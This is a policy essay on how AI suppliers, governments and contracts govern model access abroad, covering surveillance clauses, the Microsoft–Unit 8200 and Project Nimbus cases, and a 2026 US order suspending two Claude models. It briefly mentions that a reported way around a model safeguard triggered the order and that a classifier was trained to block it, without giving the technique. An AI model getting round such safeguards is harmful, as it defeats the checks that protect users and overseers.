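European companies still make some pesticides for export that the EU bans at home. The weedkiller paraquat lost its EU approval in 2007, but the Swiss company Syngenta went on making it in England for export. Public Eye, a Swiss campaign group, and Unearthed, Greenpeace UK's journalism unit, obtained official export records for 2018, when Britain was still in the EU. They reported in 2020 that companies in EU countries had notified plans to export more than 81,000 tonnes of pesticides containing substances banned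 from EU fields. Much of it was going to poorer countries. France has since banned the production and export of such products, though campaigners found that the ban left out some of the active ingredients.

The EU's AI Act has the same gap. Article 5 stops companies from selling or using a banned system in the EU, but it doesn't stop a European company from exporting one, though some surveillance tools need an export licence under separate rules. A developer could sell a Ghanaian employer software that reads workers' emotions from their faces, as long as nobody uses its output in the EU. If the software runs on a model from OpenAI or Microsoft, the supplier's contract may be the only barrier.

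For chemicals, the importing country has a say. The Rotterdam Convention, which governments adopted in 1998 and which has been in force since 2004, sets up a procedure called *prior informed consent*. It works in two ways:

- **Listed chemicals.** The treaty lists more than 50 hazardous chemicals, many of them pesticides. Each member country decides for each one whether it will accept imports, refuse them or accept them on conditions. The secretariat circulates the answers, and exporting countries must make sure that their companies respect them.
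- **Chemicals banned at home.** A country that bans or severely restricts a chemical must notify the importing country before the first export, and again each year, even if the chemical isn't on the list. The notice explains the ban and the reasons for it.

Ghana belongs to the convention, so its government can refuse a listed pesticide. If it does, it must also stop domestic production and imports from every other country. This rule prevents governments from using safety as an excuse to protect local producers. The EU also requires the importing country's explicit consent for many chemicals that the EU itself bans or severely restricts, even if the convention does not list them.

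Countries add chemicals to the Rotterdam Convention's list by consensus, so a handful of governments have been able to block chrysotile asbestos for years. A notice helps only if someone in the importing ministry has the time and knowledge to assess it, and a country can consent to a pesticide that poisons its farm workers. The convention still ensures that a government learns what another country has banned, and why, before a shipment arrives.

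No treaty gives an importing state this right over AI. In practice the supplier decides whether a country may buy, as Anthropic does through its list of supported regions, without needing the agreement of the country's government. No one has to notify Ghana's government when a model that another country restricts goes on sale in Ghana. A lender in Accra can start using a new version of Claude on the day it appears in Foundry, and the Bank of Ghana will find out only if it asks.

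## Can a contract limit what a government does to its own people?

Governments also rent these models. If a ministry in Accra signs up for Claude, the safeguards in the contract protect people the ministry has power over. Where courts rarely rule against the state, a foreign supplier's ban on surveillance or censorship may be the most valuable clause in the contract, because little else restrains the government. But a government can hide a breach more easily than a lender can, since it runs the police and decides what is secret.

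### What the suppliers ban

All three suppliers restrict state surveillance in their ordinary terms, but only Anthropic names censorship.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Microsoft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watching people | No tracking without the person's consent, live or from stored data | No monitoring or profiling without the person's authorisation | No ongoing surveillance without valid consent |
| Predicting crime | No predictive policing | No predictions based solely on profiling or personal traits | Same, with an exception for tools that support a human assessment |
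| Censorship | No finding content for a government to censor | Not named | Not named |
| Exception for governments | Separate terms, if Anthropic judges the safeguards adequate | Approval for police, intelligence and national security uses | Officials may infer sensitive facts about people where the judiciary is "fair and independent" |

OpenAI's general ban on interfering with people's human rights and Microsoft's ban on harming society could both cover censorship. However, a ministry could dispute that interpretation more easily than it could dispute a clause that mentions censorship.

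Even Anthropic's clause is unclear in some cases. It forbids a ministry's contractor from using Claude to list posts that insult the president so that the ministry can order their removal. But Anthropic allows a social network to use Claude to moderate posts under the network's own rules. Suppose the country makes insulting the president a crime, and the network uses Claude to find such posts because the law requires it. The network is then obeying local law, as Anthropic asks elsewhere in the policy, while doing something very close to what the censorship clause forbids.

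Anthropic's surveillance ban also prohibits customers from using Claude to build or improve a system for tracking people, even if Claude never handles the data. The consultant in Mali broke this part of the ban when he used Claude to design the SIM-card system.

### The company as judge of a foreign state

Each exception requires an American company to assess a government. Anthropic has left itself the most freedom, since it may adapt its limits to a government customer's "public mission and legal authorities" if it judges the remaining limits and safeguards adequate. The clause doesn't require Anthropic to assess the country's courts or elections, or to publish the adapted terms. A citizen who reads the public policy therefore can't tell which of its bans bind her own government.

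OpenAI's *Principles for National Security Partnerships* (July 2026) commits the company to considering a country's democratic governance, protection of rights, oversight and legal framework. An alliance with the United States is not enough on its own. OpenAI will not support mass domestic surveillance, high-stakes decisions without proper human judgment, or uses that evade legal limits and oversight, whoever the partner is. It expects its decisions to build up into something like case law, but promises to share these precedents only within the company.

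OpenAI defines domestic surveillance as any government's surveillance of its own population or of other people within its jurisdiction, so the principle would protect Ghanaians from surveillance by Ghana's government. It would not cover US government monitoring of people in Ghana, which would be foreign intelligence, a use OpenAI accepts under appropriate limits.

The ban on surveillance also applies to monitoring that is "unauthorized or unconstrained". A government with a compliant parliament can authorise almost anything, so only the word "unconstrained" limits it. OpenAI's ban on using AI to fabricate evidence is firmer, because whether a document is false does not depend on local law.

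Tying Microsoft's exception to independent courts makes sense because this makes the exception stricter where courts are weaker. But the company is poorly placed to apply this test to a government that buys its software. Telling a ministry that its judges are not independent could cause a diplomatic row and lose the account, and a sales office can avoid both risks by never raising the question.

Whether a ban applies may also depend on how the government gets the model. In 2023 OpenAI's terms barred military use, but the Pentagon could access its models through Microsoft's Azure, where OpenAI's policies did not apply, according to TechRadar's *The biggest losers in all of this are everyday people and civilians*, which cites several OpenAI employees. OpenAI dropped the blanket ban in 2024. The Ghanaian lender's contract does not have this gap, because Microsoft's terms for Claude in Foundry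 include Anthropic's policy.

### An Israeli intelligence unit on Microsoft's cloud

Microsoft's dispute with the Israeli military is the best-documented case of a supplier enforcing a surveillance ban against a state. Most of the people under surveillance were Palestinians in Gaza and the West Bank. They live under Israeli military power but are not Israeli citizens, so they count as Israel's "own people" only in OpenAI's wider sense of the phrase.

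In May 2025, Microsoft (2025) described its relationship with Israel's defence ministry as a standard commercial one, governed by its Acceptable Use Policy and AI Code of Conduct. Employees and campaigners had already raised concerns, and Microsoft said an internal review had found no reason to think it had broken its human rights commitments.

On 6 August the Guardian, the Israeli magazine +972 and the Hebrew outlet Local Call reported that Unit 8200, the Israeli military's signals intelligence arm, had been storing intercepted Palestinian phone calls on Azure since 2022. Berger (2025), in *Microsoft's Crackdown on Unit 8200 Reveals Tech's Intermediary Role*, writes that the unit lacked the infrastructure to hold an entire population's calls. By July 2025 the military had 11,500 terabytes of data on Microsoft's servers in the Netherlands.

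Microsoft hired the law firm Covington & Burling to investigate. On 25 September, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told employees in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that the company had found evidence for parts of the Guardian's account, including the unit's use of storage in the Netherlands and of AI services. Microsoft then disabled specific subscriptions. Smith said it did so because of a general rule that Microsoft does not provide technology for the mass surveillance of civilians in any country.

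Microsoft promises customers privacy, so the investigators never looked at the stored calls and worked instead from the company's own financial records, emails and messages. Smith admitted that the Guardian's sources had information that Microsoft could not get because of this promise. The promise protects a hospital's patients from Microsoft, but it also helps an intelligence agency hide what it is doing.

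In *Business responsibility in the Israeli-Palestine conflict* (2026), the Institute for Human Rights and Business reports that Microsoft engineers in Israel, some of them former members of the unit, had worked with it to build a separate area of the cloud to its specifications. The institute suggests that the first review cleared Microsoft partly because the best-informed people disclosed the least. The head of the Israeli subsidiary later left, and Microsoft put the subsidiary under its French management.

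The unit kept its data. The Business and Human Rights Resource Centre's *Microsoft terminates IDF's access to technology* reproduces the Guardian's finding that Unit 8200 appeared to move the calls out of the Netherlands within days of the August article. Intelligence sources said the unit planned to put them on Amazon's cloud. Israeli military officials told reporters that they had backed everything up and that the cut-off had not damaged operations.

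Microsoft confirmed the findings in its final report, *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up* (2026), and said that it still supplied the ministry with software, cloud services and AI, including translation. The contract had ended one supplier's part in the surveillance but not the surveillance itself.

### Project Nimbus: a state that negotiated the clause away

Israel's 2021 contract with Amazon and Google reportedly bars the companies from cutting off service. The $1.2 billion deal, called Project Nimbus, gives the Israeli government, including the military, access to both companies' cloud and AI services. The Intercept (2024) reviewed contract documents and an internal email showing that Google's general terms did not apply. Google and the government had instead drafted an "adjusted" policy, and it is unclear how it differs from the general terms.

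The Business and Human Rights Resource Centre's *Google, Amazon agreed to stringent unorthodox controls in Project Nimbus contract* summarizes the Guardian's 2025 report on leaked documents. According to the report, the companies may not restrict how Israeli agencies, security services and military units use the cloud, or suspend or withdraw access even if Israel violates their terms of service. Both companies deny evading any legal obligations.

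Israeli officials had anticipated roughly what later happened at Microsoft. The Wire's *No restrictions and a secret wink*, which republishes +972's investigation, reports that they feared pressure from the companies' employees and shareholders, and lawsuits by human rights groups in Europe. The Guardian reported that Microsoft's bid for Nimbus suffered because it refused some of Israel's demands. If so, Israel rejected the supplier that kept more of its power to refuse and chose two competitors that accepted the terms.

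In November 2026 the Guardian published documents about Amazon. Perspektif's *İsrail’in Filistinlileri İzlemek İçin Amazon’un Bulut Sistemini Kullandığı Ortaya Çıktı* (2026) reports that the Israeli army had moved 3.5 million photographs to Amazon's cloud to track Palestinians with facial recognition. Sigmalive's *Πώς ο ισραηλινός στρατός χρησιμοποιεί την τεχνολογία της Amazon* (2026) adds that the army had told Amazon about this use. Microsoft could at least say that it had not known how the army was using its services. If the army's Amazon account falls under the reported Nimbus terms, Amazon could not suspend it.

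Few importing states could get a contract like this. Israel had $1.2 billion to spend, several bidders and skilled engineers. A ministry in a small country will usually sign the standard terms, including the surveillance ban, so the ban is most likely to survive in countries with little bargaining power. Ghana's weak bargaining position leaves it with no say over lending rules, but it may also leave Ghana's citizens better protected on paper than Palestinians are under Nimbus.

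### Governments in Africa, Asia and Latin America

Little is publicly known about AI contracts with governments in these regions. In the closest AI case, in Mali, Anthropic closed a consultant's account rather than a government's. Companies that sell phone-hacking and network-filtering tools have dealt with such governments for longer, and their licences often limit how the state may use the tools.

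NSO Group, the Israeli maker of the Pegasus spyware, sold it on condition that governments use it only against criminals and terrorists. In 2017 Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, found attempts to use it against Mexican journalists, lawyers and soda tax campaigners. Citizen Lab also traced attacks on exiled Ethiopian journalists to software from the Italian company Hacking Team. The company suspended its service to the Ethiopian government, but emails leaked in 2015 showed it was soon discussing a new contract.

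Other suppliers did leave. Cellebrite, an Israeli company whose tools extract data from locked phones, stopped selling to Bangladesh in 2021 after reports that a paramilitary force accused of killings had bought them. The Canadian company Sandvine ended its licence in Belarus, treating the blocking of websites during the disputed 2020 election as a breach. But it kept supplying Egypt until the United States put it on a trade blacklist in 2024 over censorship and the targeting of activists. Within months it had left dozens of countries.

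In all these cases, outsiders or leaks exposed the abuse, as the Guardian did with Unit 8200. Suppliers then chose whether to act, and their choices varied with publicity and pressure from their home state. A supplier may also side with the government. In 2019 the Wall Street Journal reported that Huawei technicians had helped officials in Uganda and Zambia spy on political opponents, which Huawei denied.

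### The Pentagon tests the same clause

The American government has fought over these limits as a customer. It awarded Anthropic a contract worth up to $200 million in July 2025, and Claude spread through classified military networks, partly through Maven, a platform from the American company Palantir. Talks on new terms, in which the Pentagon demanded the phrase "any lawful use", led to a standoff in February 2026. Such a clause removes the supplier's own bans and leaves the law as the only limit. Anthropic refused, was designated a supply chain risk, and sued over the designation.

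The courts have ruled differently on two designations made under different laws. In August 2026 a federal court in California found that one was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court upheld the other by two votes to one. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (November 2026), reports that the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (October 2026). The appeals court's ruling still stood in mid-November.

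Microsoft was able to stop Unit 8200 because it had the kind of power that the majority accepted as a danger. A defence ministry outside the United States can now cite an American court's reasoning when it demands terms like those of Nimbus, or a model that the supplier can't switch off.

In *Our agreement with the Department of War*, OpenAI lists three limits: no mass domestic surveillance, no directing autonomous weapons and no high-stakes automated decisions. It criticises other labs for relying mainly on usage policies in national security work. Astral Codex Ten's *All Lawful Use* reports that critics doubted the agreement would hold, arguing that American surveillance law has wide loopholes and that the department can rewrite many of its own rules. OpenAI replies that its contract protects it against later changes in law and policy.

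The dispute is over whether the contract is governed by the law on the day of signing or on the day of use. The distinction matters much more where one party controls the legislature. If the law on the day of use applies, "any lawful use" would restrain a government only until it passed a new surveillance law, which might take a week.

### Can Washington weaken limits abroad?

The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for much of the US government, has since written its own AI clause, in force from 19 October 2026. The clause is mainly about protecting government data in language models, according to *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026), an alert from the American law firm Wiley. Where it applies, the clause overrides any conflicting supplier policy or terms of service. Suppliers must pass it down to subcontractors that design, develop,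 deploy or run the AI, and must report a material breach to the government within 72 hours.

Here the obligations flow in the opposite direction from the lender's, because the customer binds its supplier and the companies behind it. The clause overrides a surveillance ban only where the two conflict, and it covers only American government purchases, so Anthropic's policy applies unchanged to a ministry in Accra.

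Pressure could still travel indirectly. Tillipman, a specialist in government contracting, argues that procurement is weak at constraining what the government does with AI but highly effective at controlling its suppliers. *'Voluntary' Until the Government Is Your Customer* (Tillipman, 2026) notes that a June 2026 presidential memorandum tells defence and intelligence agencies to end contracts, where the law allows, with companies whose conduct shows a pattern inconsistent with the memorandum's AI policies. This includes work the companies do as subcontractors. A lab that wants federal business therefore has reason to write fewer limits.

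She also describes how a government's buying rule can change a product for everyone. Congress once required federal agencies to buy technology that people with disabilities could use, and vendors found it cheaper to build accessibility into every version. Similarly, a lab that trained a model to assist with surveillance for Washington might sell that model elsewhere. But a lab can easily vary a contract clause by customer, waiving it for the Pentagon and keeping it for everyone else.

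So far the published limits have survived. Anthropic's policy of 12 November 2026, which took effect after the appeals court ruled against the company, still bans surveillance and predictive policing worldwide. OpenAI's November policy sets out its approval requirements for national security and police work. The limits are more likely to weaken in private agreements with governments that have the power to bargain, where outsiders will struggle to see the changes.

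When the Pentagon blacklisted Anthropic over its refusal, military contractors had to stop dealing with the company. If Ghana's government did the same, Anthropic would lose only a small market. A lab can therefore enforce its policy against an importing state without losing much business, unless Washington wants that state to have the service.

### What the people affected can do

The people a surveillance clause protects usually don't know it exists. Palestinians learned about the stored calls from newspapers, and about the Nimbus terms from a leak. Privacy International, a British campaign group, complains in *From Big Oil to Big Algorithm* that the public can't see how AI models in public services store and process people's data. It adds that British officials call their arrangements with AI companies "collaborations" rather than "procurement".

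The Israeli government did secure notice for itself. The leaked Nimbus documents describe a "winking mechanism", a coded payment by which Google or Amazon would secretly tell Israel that it had given Israeli data to a foreign authority. Nobody owed similar notice to the people the data described. Anthropic requires notice when AI helps decide a person's public benefits, but a person whom the police are tracking gets none.

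People who do find out have no claim under the contract. Before settling the matter, Microsoft gave the Israeli ministry a chance to show that its use complied with the terms. It reported no similar hearing or compensation for the people whose calls the unit had recorded. A contract could be drafted to give them a claim, since the EU's standard clauses for data transfers already let people who signed nothing sue both companies.

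Nobody independent reviews the supplier's decision either. Microsoft chose and paid the law firm that investigated it. The five follow-up steps in its final report concern its own contract reviews, security clearances, policies, staff guidance and an anonymous channel for employees to raise concerns. These steps may well help Microsoft catch the next case sooner, especially the channel, because employees in Israel seem to have known things that headquarters did not. But a Palestinian can't use the channel, and no outside body can overrule Microsoft if it decides to do nothing.

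In *Our approach to government and national security partnerships* (2026), OpenAI argues that democratic processes should settle the most consequential questions and that companies should help to inform them. It also wants government overseers to have access to risky systems, with audit logs where needed. This is reasonable in a country with a working parliament and courts, but in a country without them, the overseers may answer to the minister who ordered the surveillance.

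What outside review exists comes from public law. IHRB notes that Microsoft was alarmed by its exposure to European law through its servers in Europe. Anadolu's *Rights groups accuse Microsoft of facilitating Israeli ‘apartheid’ via military permit app* reports that on 7 December 2026 two campaign groups asked the Dutch data protection authority to investigate Microsoft for hosting Al Munasseq, an app that Palestinians must use to request Israeli permits for work, medical care or family visits. The groups say a whistleblower's records show that servers in the Netherlands handle the app's monitoring and security functions. People in an African country might be able to file a similar complaint if their government used European servers, but not if the contract placed the data in Virginia or Johannesburg.

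### A refusal can be faster than a court

The best argument for leaving suppliers this power is speed. A supplier needs no judge's permission to disable an account, and Microsoft acted 50 days after the Guardian's article. Few courts would have ruled on a secret intelligence programme in that time, and Berger points out that courts in many democracies defer to the executive on national security. He doubts that watchdogs inside the security services would do better, particularly after an attack like that of 7 October 2023, when pressure to collect more data is strongest.

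This is a good reason not to dismiss the clauses, since a few months without surveillance may matter more to the person being watched than a court judgment years later. But the programme had run for about three years before the article, and although Microsoft acted faster than a court would have, it was much slower than the unit, which moved its data in days.

A supplier's refusal would have more effect on a government that depended on one foreign cloud and lacked the staff to move its systems. A mistaken refusal could also do such a government more harm, because the same supplier might hold its hospital and tax records. Microsoft reduced that risk in Israel by disabling particular subscriptions and leaving the rest, including its cybersecurity work, in place.

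Berger expects security agencies to avoid foreign suppliers if cut-offs become common. He suggests American lawmakers consider giving the federal government a say in these decisions, but warns that this could lead to hasty limits on companies. People in an importing state would then depend on how both the company and Washington view their government, which Washington may count as an ally.

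## Who can change the rules or cut off access

Microsoft disabled Unit 8200's subscriptions because of what the unit had done. Suppliers can also change their rules or withdraw a product for customers who have broken no terms. Sometimes their home government orders them to, as the US government did in June 2026 with Anthropic's two newest models.

### How much notice customers get

Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft can all change their terms without asking the customer. Under the standard terms they used in 2025, customers could expect this much warning:

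| What the supplier does | Usual notice | Exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic changes its commercial terms | 30 days | Immediate for new services or changes in the law |
| Anthropic ends the contract although the customer is not at fault | 30 days | Immediate if it believes the law forbids it to serve the customer |
| OpenAI makes a change that materially affects the customer | At least 30 days | Less if the law requires the change |
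| Microsoft drops an online service or a major feature | 12 months | Less for security, legal or performance reasons |

Large customers may negotiate longer periods. The lender in Accra would probably get the standard ones, and if it disliked a change, its only option would be to stop using the service.

Thirty days' notice is short for some changes. When Anthropic extended its high-risk duties to back-office use, a lender that had relied on the old wording to process 2,000 applications a day would have needed about 21 more loan officers. With a month's notice, it would have had to hire and train them in that time, stop using Claude for loans, or break the contract.

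New models can also come with new conditions. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it made 30-day data retention a condition of use for all customers, so that it could study attempts to get around the model's safeguards. A bank that had negotiated zero data retention had to accept retention to use Fable or stay on an older model.

A supplier can also withdraw from a country. If Anthropic took Ghana off its list of supported regions, the lender would lose its right to use Claude. Microsoft's Product Terms have allowed the company to modify or end a product in any country where a government requirement singles out Microsoft, makes it a hardship to keep offering the product, or seems to conflict with the terms. If Ghana's parliament passed an AI law that Microsoft found too burdensome, the company could withdraw the product. In June 2024 OpenAI gave developers in China and other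 unsupported places about two weeks' notice before blocking their traffic.

Most of these contracts let the provider shorten or skip the notice period when the law requires it, even if the law is not that of the customer's country. In July 2025 the European Union imposed sanctions on Nayara Energy, an Indian refiner partly owned by Russia's Rosneft. Microsoft, an American company, suspended Nayara's accounts within days, although India does not apply EU sanctions. Nayara sued in the Delhi High Court, and Microsoft restored the service before the court had ruled. A small lender may not have the money for lawyers that Nayara had, or a nearby court that would hear its case quickly.

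Anthropic's 2025 terms also let the company suspend a service immediately if the law prohibited it from providing it. The company promised to make reasonable efforts to notify customers but accepted no liability for their losses.

### Eighteen days in June 2026

Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on Tuesday 9 June. It gave Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, only to selected organisations that defend computer systems. In the weeks before the release, it had tested Fable's safeguards with the US government, the United Kingdom's AI Security Institute and private groups. A source at Anthropic told Axios (2026) that the US government had explicitly approved the release.

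At 1 pm in Washington on Friday 12 June, American officials phoned Anthropic and told it to withdraw both models because of a national security threat, without giving details. The trigger was a reported way around one of Fable 5's safeguards. At 5:21 pm the company received a letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, requiring it to get an individual licence before exporting either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026).

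The order also applied to foreigners in the United States, because American export law can treat giving them controlled technology as an export to their home countries, known as a *deemed export*. Anthropic's foreign employees lost access along with customers in Accra and London.

The order still allowed Americans to use the models, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time (*Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026). It therefore shut off both models for everyone, and users had lost Fable by about 10 pm. Claude Opus 4.8 and the other older models kept working. Anthropic apologised to customers that evening in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It agreed that governments should be able to block unsafe releases, but only through a transparent and fair legal process based on technical facts, and said the order had not followed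 such a process.

Most of the protests over the next two weeks came from Americans. By 14 June more than 40 security specialists had signed a letter asking the government to reverse the order. Bloomberg published the Commerce letter on 16 June, four days after it took effect. On 18 June two Democrats and two Republicans in the House of Representatives asked Lutnick what criteria and evidence he had used, and whether he had held other companies' models to the same standard (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026). On 23 June a customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order.

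On Friday 26 June Lutnick let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to approved organisations and their foreign staff. The approved list covered more than 100 American companies and federal agencies (Bove, *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, 2026). Lutnick reserved the right to change it "at any time" (Axios, *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*, 2026). Fable 5 remained unavailable to everyone.

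Lutnick lifted the controls on both models on Tuesday 30 June. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier to block the reported technique. It had also promised to give the American government early access to important new models and their safeguards to test before release, to report serious misuse quickly, and to set aside staff and computing power for joint research. *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (Baran, 2026) reports that Lutnick can reimpose the licence requirement if Anthropic breaks its commitments or circumstances change.

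Fable returned to Anthropic's own services on 1 July. Customers of Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds had to wait until Anthropic could re-enable it there, so a lender that bought Claude through Foundry would have been among the last to get it back.

### Could Commerce do it again?

Commerce used an *is-informed letter*, a confidential notice to one company that it needs a licence for certain exports. The other departments that review licence applications did not have to approve it. Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, confirmed at a House hearing in July that there had been no interagency review and said none was required, according to S&P Global (2026).

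The legal basis was thin. Lutnick relied partly on a rule about military intelligence in countries such as China and Russia, yet his order covered all foreigners. Commerce also had to treat letting someone query the model over the internet as exporting it. In three advisory opinions between 2009 and 2014, it had said that remote access to software was not an export if the customer received no technology or source code. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) adds that Congress was considering a bill to give Commerce power over remote access, which suggests that Commerce lacked that power at the time.

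A user of Fable sees only its answers, not the files that make up the model. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* considers the government's likely reply, that distillation can extract the technology from those answers. It finds the argument weak because the deemed-export rule excludes finished programs, even though engineers can, with effort, reconstruct source code from them.

These doubts did not help customers in June. Anthropic complied within hours and negotiated instead of suing. Its customers abroad had no contract with the Commerce Department and probably no practical way to challenge the order. A court might rule against such an order, but a few weeks under it are enough to change a product.

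### What changed for users abroad

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, and its first bans began to apply almost four years later. The US Commerce Department took 18 days to get a new safeguard into a product sold around the world, and it needed no new legislation. Bradford's account of the Brussels effect depends on a market too large for companies to leave. In June the United States relied instead on its direct legal power over Anthropic, regardless of where the company's customers were.

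The new classifier applies to everyone. Anthropic reports that it blocks the reported technique in more than 99 per cent of cases, but also stops more harmless requests during ordinary programming. When a request is blocked, Fable passes it to Opus 4.8 and notifies the user. A programmer fixing the lender's loan app in Accra therefore gets the weaker model more often. The tradeoff may well be worthwhile, but nobody in Ghana took part in deciding that.

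Importing states played no role in the order or in the talks that ended it. Members of the Rotterdam Convention must notify Ghana, with reasons, before they export a pesticide there that they have banned at home, but the United States never ratified that treaty, and no equivalent exists for AI. The letter gave even Anthropic few reasons. To end the order, Anthropic made promises only to the US government, including one to show American officials its threat intelligence reports before publication. If it kept that promise, US officials could read the September cases from Kenya and Mali before the public in either country could.

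A lender that used Fable to assess loan applicants could have switched to Opus 4.8 on the night of 12 June. But Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) warns that companies may need to validate a replacement model before they rely on it, and that some may not know which of their systems call the suspended one. Microsoft's code requires the lender to test its application thoroughly, so a model that judges applicants a little differently would need new tests. The lender could pause automated lending during those tests, or continue with an untested model and risk breaching the code.

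The worldwide shutdown of Fable may have included Americans only because Anthropic could not sort users by nationality. The pressure to lift the order came largely from American security experts, members of Congress and businesses, who might have cared less if they had kept their own access. Greenberg Traurig now advises companies to work out which of their users are foreign nationals, and Anthropic has tightened its checks on identity and ownership. As suppliers get better at identifying foreign users, it becomes easier for Washington to cut off only foreigners.

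### India asks for a guarantee

India is Anthropic's second-largest market, with 5.8 per cent of Claude.ai use, according to The Wire. On 11 June, the day before the order, Tata Consultancy Services, India's largest exporter of software services, announced a deal to train 50,000 employees on Claude. Prokerala's *US AI curbs show need for India's sovereign AI* (2026) reports that Tejasvi Surya, a member of parliament for the ruling party, complained that the United States had cut off every foreigner "overnight, without notice".

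Business leaders disagreed about what to do. Mohandas Pai, a former finance chief of the software company Infosys, called for a national AI fund of 500 billion rupees (about $5 billion) a year, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic's model shutdown just handed India's sovereign AI movement its strongest argument*. That is almost five times the total budget of the government's existing IndiaAI Mission. Sridhar Vembu, founder of the software company Zoho, wanted Indian organisations to use smaller open-source models, including Chinese ones.

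Others doubted that India should compete at the frontier. Lightspeed investor Hemant Mohapatra thought talent and computing power mattered more than money, and India is short of computing power. According to Outlook Business, Infosys co-founder Nandan Nilekani and Tata Consultancy Services chairman N. Chandrasekaran had argued that applications would create more value than a race to build the largest models. But applications built on American models remain exposed to further US orders.

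S. Krishnan, the top civil servant in India's IT ministry, raised the matter with Washington in late June at a meeting of Pax Silica, a US-led group of countries that cooperate on supply chains for chips and minerals. "We can't have abrupt cutoffs," he said. Deccan Chronicle's *US Assures India AI Access Won't Be Cut Off* quotes him as saying the US had assured India that access, once provided, would continue.

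In The Tribune's *US says in talks with India on Anthropic Fable model rollout*, Krishnan described the assurance more narrowly, as covering "trusted partners", and Washington decides who those are. Both versions come from the Indian side, and neither is a binding commitment. Within a week Lutnick had reserved the right to reimpose controls on the same models.

Krishnan asked for reliable supply and wanted at least three or four trusted suppliers for important technologies. He did not publicly ask for a role in deciding when a model is safe enough to sell, and he repeated India's position that it was too early to regulate AI. Having several suppliers is a sensible way to reduce the damage from a cut-off, but it leaves each supplier's home state in charge of that supplier's safety rules. Kumar reports in *Govt To Double Down On Indigenous AI Infra Development* that the Indian government has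 also begun planning AI infrastructure under domestic control.

India could at least get a meeting with a US under secretary of state within two weeks. Ghana is a far smaller market, and its banks and ministries would probably have had to rely on Anthropic's website for updates.

### Review before release

On 2 June, ten days before the letter, the White House issued Executive Order 14409 on advanced AI. The order directs federal agencies to set up a voluntary scheme in which developers can give the government access to their most capable models up to 30 days before release. Officials and the developer can also choose "trusted partners" to receive a model early. Agencies had until August to create a formal process for assessing models' hacking and cyber defence abilities.

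The scheme is formally voluntary, but Kessler told the House hearing that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they don't follow it. Labs that saw Anthropic lose its two best models in one evening have good reason to take part. In late June, OpenAI limited the first release of its GPT-5.6 models to a small group of partners at the government's request. It called this a short-term step and said the reviews were not sustainable in the long term.

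The review could delay a model's arrival in an importing state by weeks or determine which safeguards it comes with. A lender's contract in Accra wouldn't show either effect, because the American government and the lab settle these matters before the product goes on sale.

It is much less clear what part foreign governments can play. Britain's AI Security Institute tested Fable's safeguards before launch, so a foreign state can take part if a lab invites it and the state has the skills. The Indian press reported in early June that India was among the countries with access to an earlier version of Mythos. But when the controls ended, Anthropic was still coordinating with the US government on giving Mythos 5 to partners abroad. Several questions remain open:

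- whether a foreign government can ask for a test on a risk that matters locally, such as fraud in its own languages;
- whether it can see the results of American tests;
- how a foreign ministry or bank becomes a "trusted partner", and who can remove it;
- whether anyone will warn other governments before a restriction takes effect.

Indian officials do not seem to have settled these questions either. *US-India AI Technology Approvals and Security Talks* (2026) reports that they said on 30 June that the United States was still working through its approvals and wanted some restrictions in place before models spread widely.

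### Chips, data centres and the customer's owners

Washington can also reach importing countries through the chips in their data centres. A Chinese company that can't buy advanced American chips may be able to rent computing power from a data centre in Malaysia that has them. In November 2026 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued a rule to restrict such rentals. It took effect on publication, 19 November, and is open for public comment until 19 January 2027.

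Under the rule, a seller needs a licence to supply advanced AI chips anywhere in the world if it knows that the data centre receiving them will provide significant computing to certain customers. These are companies with headquarters in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo, or with an ultimate parent there. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that "significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure of a chip's speed and precision. An Nvidia H100 chip scores a little under 16,000 units, so the limit is about 760 of them:

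$$\frac{12{,}000{,}000}{15{,}800} \approx 760$$

The limit is low by the standards of the companies that train frontier models. BIS adds up the capacity of linked sites, so an operator can't stay under the limit by spreading one customer's work across several buildings. A change of use can also require a licence, for example if a data centre bought its chips to serve local banks and later rents them to a Chinese company. This applies even if the current owner had no part in the original purchase. Operators that already served such customers above the limit have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions".

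A separate part of the rule requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, whoever the data centre's customers are. Lutnick judged these countries to have a "higher-than-normal risk" of chips being diverted, according to Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*.

Buyers headquartered in the United States are exempt from the licence requirement, as long as the exporter reports the sale. Microsoft could therefore bring chips into its own data centre in São Paulo without the licence that a Brazilian rival would need. This slows the expansion of local clouds and makes customers more likely to choose American clouds, which come with the American terms described earlier. Brazil was on the list even though Cai and Guan counted it among the countries with more room to bargain.

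The rule binds people who handle chips, but its effects could pass through contracts to firms that never handle them. If a Malaysian operator in Johor wants to buy 2,000 H100s, the seller needs to know who will use them. In American export law, knowledge includes being aware of a high probability that something is true, and a seller can't avoid it by deliberately not asking. The seller will probably want a list of the operator's main customers and their owners, and a promise to report changes and stay within the limit.

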